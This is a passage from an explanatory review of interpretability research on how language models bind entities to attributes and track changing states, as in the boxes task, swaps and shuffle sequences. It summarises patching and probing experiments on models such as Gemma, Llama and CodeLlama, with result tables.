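| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

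The full formula scores 0.95 on average, while the exact positional rule, which assumes that the positional signal always selects exactly one group, scores 0.44. Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise this gap, but much of it comes from that assumption. A blurred positional signal alone averages about 0.76, so the other two mechanisms account for the rise from 0.76 to 0.95. The formula also predicts average behaviour, because each target combines 150 patched runs, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that it predicts 95% of individual answers.

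The formula adds the signals, but their effects aren't entirely independent. When the lexical and positional signals favoured groups close to each other, the lexical peak grew and the positional one shrank. A nearby reflexive signal suppressed the lexical one. These interactions are evidently small enough for a plain sum to fit well.

In an ordinary prompt, all the signals point to the same group. When the researchers patched in vectors whose positional signal agreed with the lexical or the reflexive one, Gemma consistently gave the answer that both signals indicated. A blurred positional signal may therefore do little harm as long as a sharp signal is also available.

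Longer texts weaken that protection. As more filler was added between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional one became less precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### The same sum inside an attention head

The signals also add up in the match scores between an attention head's query and key vectors. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split these scores into parts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. In each prompt, they paired nine objects with boxes and asked which box held a given object.

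To isolate the part that depends on order, they compared how queries and keys matched when a box had the same place in the list as the object in question and when it didn't. For the lexical part, they changed only the object that the question asked about. Order took up 2 or 3 dimensions of a head's vectors and lexical identity 9 or 10. The score for each box is then a sum:

match score = order part + lexical part + unexplained part

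When Lee and colleagues swapped either the order part or the lexical part between the keys of two boxes, some of the head's attention moved to the wrong box. Swapping both moved most of it. In one example, the order part also gave some support to one wrong box and the lexical part to another. Part of the account remains unexplained because the method finds only the features that researchers specify in advance. The researchers also studied only heads that picked out the right box at least 30% of the time.

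### When training produces tags

Small models can learn binding IDs from scratch. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right next word is "tall". The real sequences used arbitrary tokens in new combinations, so the networks couldn't rely on associations between particular words.

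Exchanging the tags switched the answer to the other attribute in 100% of cases with a large vocabulary, but in only 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens. Five tokens allow at most 800 different prompts, few enough for a network to memorise. This result fits the earlier experiments on invented facts, where models learned to combine facts when memorising every combination would have taken more storage.

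The rate also fell to 44% when every token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training. Li and Webb take this as further evidence that varied data produces the mechanism. It's weaker evidence than the vocabulary result, because knowing that "tall" is always an attribute doesn't reveal whose attribute it is. They describe measuring the rate in such experiments on prompts that reversed the tokens' roles, so the network may have learned tags that worked only for tokens in familiar roles.

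A network without attention, which received the whole sequence at once, also reached 100%. Binding by tag therefore doesn't depend on the attention heads that carry it out in language models, though nobody has worked out how this network does it.

### A small ensemble of general rules

The three retrieval mechanisms resemble a heuristic ensemble. Their contributions add up, much as separate signals do in factual recall. The positional mechanism also fits the definition of a heuristic, because it works at the ends of a list but, when used alone, fails in the middle. The lexical mechanism is also limited, since it can't retrieve a word that came before the one in the question.

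But the binding mechanisms are more general than most members of the ensembles in other tasks. The neuron L1N421 in Othello-GPT responds to one move, and one head in Pythia promotes basketball and no other sport. Each binding mechanism works for people and foods, objects and boxes, or musicians and instruments, and can be described in one sentence. There are only three of them, whereas a collection of facts or board patterns needs a separate entry for each case.

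The procedure is easy to describe but inexact. A program that stored each pair in a table would find the tenth as reliably as the first, while these models have a blurred index and two partial substitutes for it. The blurring has a general pattern, unlike the arithmetic neurons that skip some matching sums for no apparent reason. If the sharp signals fail, the model's wrong choices should be groups near the right one.

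In a test on Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted vectors whose lexical or reflexive signal pointed to a word that wasn't in the prompt. The model relied on the positional signal instead, and its answers scattered around the group which that signal indicated.

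## Keeping track of entities when their state changes

In the binding tests, each attribute stayed with the same entity throughout the prompt, but many texts describe changes. In a recipe, for example, eggs go into a bowl and later, as part of the batter, into a tin. To answer questions about such a text, a language model has to combine the first description with later changes. Researchers call this ability entity tracking.

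### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced a widely used test of this ability in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 operations that put objects into a box, remove them or move them to another box. A shortened example is "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1. Put the watch into Box 1. Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. Remove the peach from Box 1. Box 1 contains the". The right answer is the watch and the apple. A model that only looked up the original contents of Box 1 would answer "peach".

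Kim and Schuster designed the task after re-examining a 2021 study by Li, Nye and Andreas, in which a probe recovered the contents of about 76% of the beakers in texts about pouring liquids. In 87.6% of cases, the beaker either still had its original contents or was empty, and a single instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" is enough to show that a beaker is empty. On the remaining 12.4%, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time. The boxes task therefore has no operation that simply empties a box.

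Of the models Kim and Schuster first tested, only the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had trained on a lot of code, could track state changes. The task may understate how well smaller models track entities in ordinary text. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports much better results on natural stories, which people tracked far from perfectly.

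A model can also solve the basic version without working out any intermediate states. Every operation names the objects it affects, so an object's final location depends only on the last sentence that mentions it. In the example, the last mention of the peach removes it, while the last mentions of the watch and the apple place them in Box 1. Kim and Schuster also made harder versions. One includes the operation "Move contents of Box N to Box M", which doesn't name any objects, so a model has to work out what Box N contained at that point.

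### Two ways to handle a swap

A swap has the same effect. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text continues "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" and asks what Box R contains. The last sentence to mention the sock still places it in Box S, so the last-mention method fails. A model could reach the right answer, "sock", in two ways:

- **Update the full state.** After the swap, the model represents the new contents of all three boxes (R: sock, S: rabbit, T: toy). When the question arrives, it reads off the entry for Box R.
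- **Wait for the question.** The model keeps the original pairs and a separate record of the swap. When the question names Box R, it uses the swap to get from R to S, then retrieves the object that was originally in S.

Both methods are exact, but they store different things. If the text also swaps Boxes S and T and asks about Box T, a model that waits must trace T back to S and then S back to R to find the rabbit. Each relevant swap can add a lookup, as each link does in a multi-hop question. Updating the full state also creates long chains, because each new state depends on the previous one, as with Othello boards.

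### The lookup before anything changes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how Llama-7B answers when the text contains no operations. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that tests the connections between particular components. For a prompt that ends "Box F contains the", they found 72 attention heads that work in four steps:

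1. Heads at the earlier mention of "F" collect information from the surrounding phrase.
2. Heads at the "F" in the question find the position of the right object in the list.
3. Heads at the last token, "the", receive that position.
4. Later heads at the same token use the position to attend to the object and copy it.

When the researchers kept the 72 heads and replaced each remaining head's output with its average, the model still answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as the full model. Guessing one of the seven objects would give 14%, and keeping random sets of heads instead gave about zero.

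Two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time. In these models, the original 72 heads alone scored 72% to 73%. A new search found 175 heads, including most of the original 72, so fine-tuning seems to have extended the existing circuit instead of building a different one.

Prakash and colleagues then took the outputs of the heads that fetch the object in the fine-tuned models and copied them into Llama-7B, which raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Those outputs already contain the answer, so this result doesn't identify the source of the improvement very precisely. Copying the position signal also raised accuracy substantially, which is better evidence that fine-tuning improved the lookup itself.

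### Waiting for the question

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (May 2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues studied the full task, with puts, removals and moves. They ran most of their experiments on CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama further trained on code, and some on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B.

They first trained linear probes on the vector at the last word before the answer. One set predicted which of the seven boxes held each object, and another predicted only whether the object was in the box the question named. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing, and the second was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 90% overstates how cleanly the vector represents the box's contents, because most mentioned objects are in other boxes. Only 57% of the objects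 that the probes placed in the box were actually there.

Probes at the box numbers within the operations did much worse. Only 13% of the objects they predicted to be in a box were actually there. The model therefore seems to work out a box's contents after the question names the box.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model then applies the operations one by one. If it did, the box's earlier states should be easiest to read in earlier layers. But in both CodeLlama and Llama 70B, earlier and final states became readable around the same layers. The researchers conclude that the models collect the relevant information in parallel.

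The model could still have a full description of the boxes in a form that these probes can't read, as with the first linear probes on Othello-GPT. The way the model handles individual operations fits parallel collection, which strengthens the case for it.

### Tags for adding and removing

For put operations, CodeLlama uses a lookup much like the one in Llama-7B. Some of the heads that read an added object differ from those that read an original one. But the positions of both kinds of object reach the last token through nearly the same directions in the residual stream, so the lookup is fairly general.

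The model handles removals differently. Tang and colleagues compared prompts with and without a phrase such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Adding the phrase made "jar" rank lower among the objects, even when the question was about a different box. The effect was stronger when the question was about Box 2, so the model also uses the box number to some extent.

Probes could detect that an object had been removed at both the object's name and the box number in the removal phrase. To find out which signal the model uses, the researchers erased each one separately. Erasing the signal at "jar" often made the model name the jar again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The signal the model uses therefore marks the jar as removed without specifying the box. In the original task, only one box contains a jar at any time, so suppressing "jar" everywhere gives the right answer.

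Moving an object combines the two operations. The object's name carries a removal tag, and the new box's number carries a tag for the object's presence there. Presumably the presence tag outweighs the removal tag when the question is about the new box. Tang and colleagues looked for the specific heads that use the removal tag but did not find them.

### Predicting the errors

If a removal suppresses an object everywhere, the model should fail on prompts where the same object ought to remain in some box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three such cases, which the original task doesn't include:

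- **Wrong box:** the hat is in Box 3, the text removes "the hat" from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3.
- **Two of a kind:** Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, the text removes the pill from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3.
- **Return:** the text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0, and the question is about Box 0.

The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out, and how often erasing the removal tag in a single layer repaired those failures.

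| Case | CodeLlama 13B, left out | Repaired | Llama 70B, left out | Repaired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two of a kind | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Return | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The researchers predicted these failures from the removal tag before testing for them. The pills are the clearest example. The hat example is less clear because the instruction contradicts the text, and a person might also conclude that the hat is gone.

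Not every omission comes from the tag. After a single put, CodeLlama named all the right objects only 19% of the time, usually listing either the original contents or the added object but not both. The repairs show that the tag is nevertheless responsible for most of the failures in the first two cases. In the return case, the model also has to take the order of the operations into account, which erasing a tag can't supply. Llama 70B almost always got this case right, so its use of order must be better than a permanent removal tag would allow. (Its repair rate there is based on about three failures.)

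These models also make many errors on the ordinary task. With two solved examples in the prompt, Llama 70B's accuracy fell from 91% when one operation affected the box in question to 57% when seven did. Most of the experiments used CodeLlama without examples, and its accuracy in that setting never exceeded 29%. The researchers mostly analysed prompts where the model at least began its answer correctly, so a model that tracks state changes better could work differently.

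### Redirecting the lookup after a swap

Oh and Demberg (June 2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied swaps like the one between the rabbit and the sock. They reported that four Gemma and Llama models apply the swap only once the question is asked, by redirecting the lookup from the box named in the question to the box it was swapped with.

They first inserted vectors from one prompt into another that differed in a single box or object. In Gemma 2 9B, information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the answer position, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. This rules out the possibility that the model stored a new copy of the sock with Box R, but it could still have updated every box's binding ID and fetched the sock from its old position.

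A further test checked whether the model had updated all the boxes by the end of the swap sentence. If it had, replacing the vector at that sentence's full stop should have changed the answers for every affected box. The replacement had a clear effect only for the box named in the original question. Replacing the vector just before the answer had a stronger effect for all the boxes, but this is less informative because the answer must reach that position whatever method the model uses.

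Path patching then identified up to five groups of heads. In the full version of the circuit:

1. binding anchor heads record the identity of a box at its original mention;
2. swap position transmitters carry this information through the swap sentence;
3. position updaters redirect the lookup from Box R to Box S;
4. dereferencers bring the new position to the end of the prompt;
5. answer retrievers attend to "sock" and raise its score.

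The table compares how well each full model and its circuit alone choose among the three objects. Random sets of the same number of heads scored 34% to 38%, about the same as guessing.

| Model | Full model | Circuit alone | Heads in circuit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 89% | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 91% | 83 of 768 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71% | 71% | 42 of 672 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 84% | 40 of 1,024 |

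The binding anchors aren't always necessary. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B, none remained after the researchers removed heads that contributed little, perhaps because the same information was already in the residual stream.

To test the dereferencers, Oh and Demberg wrote a second prompt in which the correct object was first in the list instead of second. They copied only these heads' attention weights from the second prompt into the model's run on the original. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, by 6.79. The heads therefore help select a position in the list.

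If the dereferencers find that position by matching binding IDs, changing the ID in either the query or the keys should redirect their attention, and changing both should leave it where it was. In Gemma 2 9B, the pair that received the most attention switched in 47% of cases after a change to the query, 31% after a change to the keys and 12% after both. Random changes caused a switch in 6%. The effects were much weaker in Gemma 3 12B. In both Llama models, changing the query did little, and changing both sides did not restore the original attention. Evidence for a redirected lookup covers several models, but the evidence that it works by matching binding IDs comes mainly from Gemma 2 9B.

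In the experiments, models had to apply only one relevant swap. Adding two boxes and an irrelevant swap gave similar results, but that doesn't test whether the circuit can follow a chain such as T to S to R.

### Long chains of shuffles

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied much longer chains. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the current order of three or five objects after each shuffle in a sequence of 100.

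Applying the shuffles one at a time would take about 100 layers, but a much shallower method exists. Two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, which one can work out without knowing how the objects were arranged at the start. For four shuffles a, b, c and d,

abcd = (ab)(cd)

so one layer can combine neighbouring pairs, and the next can combine the results into groups of four. Each layer doubles the length, and seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles because 2⁷ = 128. The researchers call this the associative algorithm. It is harder to apply to Othello, where the discs that a move flips depend on the board.

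Some models showed the pattern this method predicts. Probes could read the result of longer sequences at deeper layers, with the length growing roughly exponentially with depth. Activation patching showed that later layers depended on fewer, more widely spaced positions.

Other models first computed the parity of the result. Any shuffle can be made by repeatedly swapping two objects, and the number of swaps needed for a given shuffle is either always odd or always even. The parity of the whole sequence depends only on how many of its shuffles are odd. Knowing it rules out half of the possible orders, leaving 3 of 6 for three objects or 60 of 120 for five. In these models, some early heads attended mostly to odd shuffles. Later layers used an associative process to choose among the remaining orders.

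Li, Guo and Andreas call parity a heuristic, but it always correctly rules out half of the possible orders. A separate step has to choose among the remaining orders, and that step seems to be the weaker part. On sequences longer than those in training, these models kept getting the parity right after they had started to get the order wrong. The models that used only the associative method generally did better on longer sequences, but their accuracy also fell sharply beyond a certain length, even though both methods are short and systematic.

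The same kind of model could learn either method, and sometimes only the order of its training data determined which. Training a model to predict parity beforehand made it more likely to learn the parity method. The researchers caution that their tests can rule out some algorithms but can't prove that a model follows one exactly.

### A record of changes or a world model

The shuffle models had to output the full order after every step, so their training directly rewarded keeping the state up to date. A model trained on ordinary text can look back at earlier sentences when a question arrives, and it needs to find the contents of only one box. Tang and colleagues suggest that naming the objects in each operation may also discourage step-by-step tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes the general case from easier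 problems in which updates only write new values.

If a world model has to represent the state of the whole world as it changes, these experiments give little evidence that the language models have one. The models seem to store something closer to a record of pairs and changes, and to work out part of the state from it when it is needed. This method isn't necessarily a heuristic, because a program that stored every operation and applied the relevant ones in order when queried would always give the right answer.

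The mechanisms for looking up, adding and swapping objects are also short, and they work for arbitrary boxes and objects. The removal tag, however, discards the box number, which is sometimes needed to answer correctly. The tag is a single broad heuristic inside a fairly general procedure, and there is no sign so far of a large collection of special cases.

Operations that don't name their objects, such as "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", would be a harder test of that procedure, because the sentence has no object name that could carry a removal tag. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) used a version of the boxes task with 32 operations and implicit moves like this one, and argues that the resulting chains are harder for standard transformers. To handle a long series of these moves, a model would need to follow the boxes back through the text, combine the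 moves as the associative algorithm does, or keep the contents up to date.
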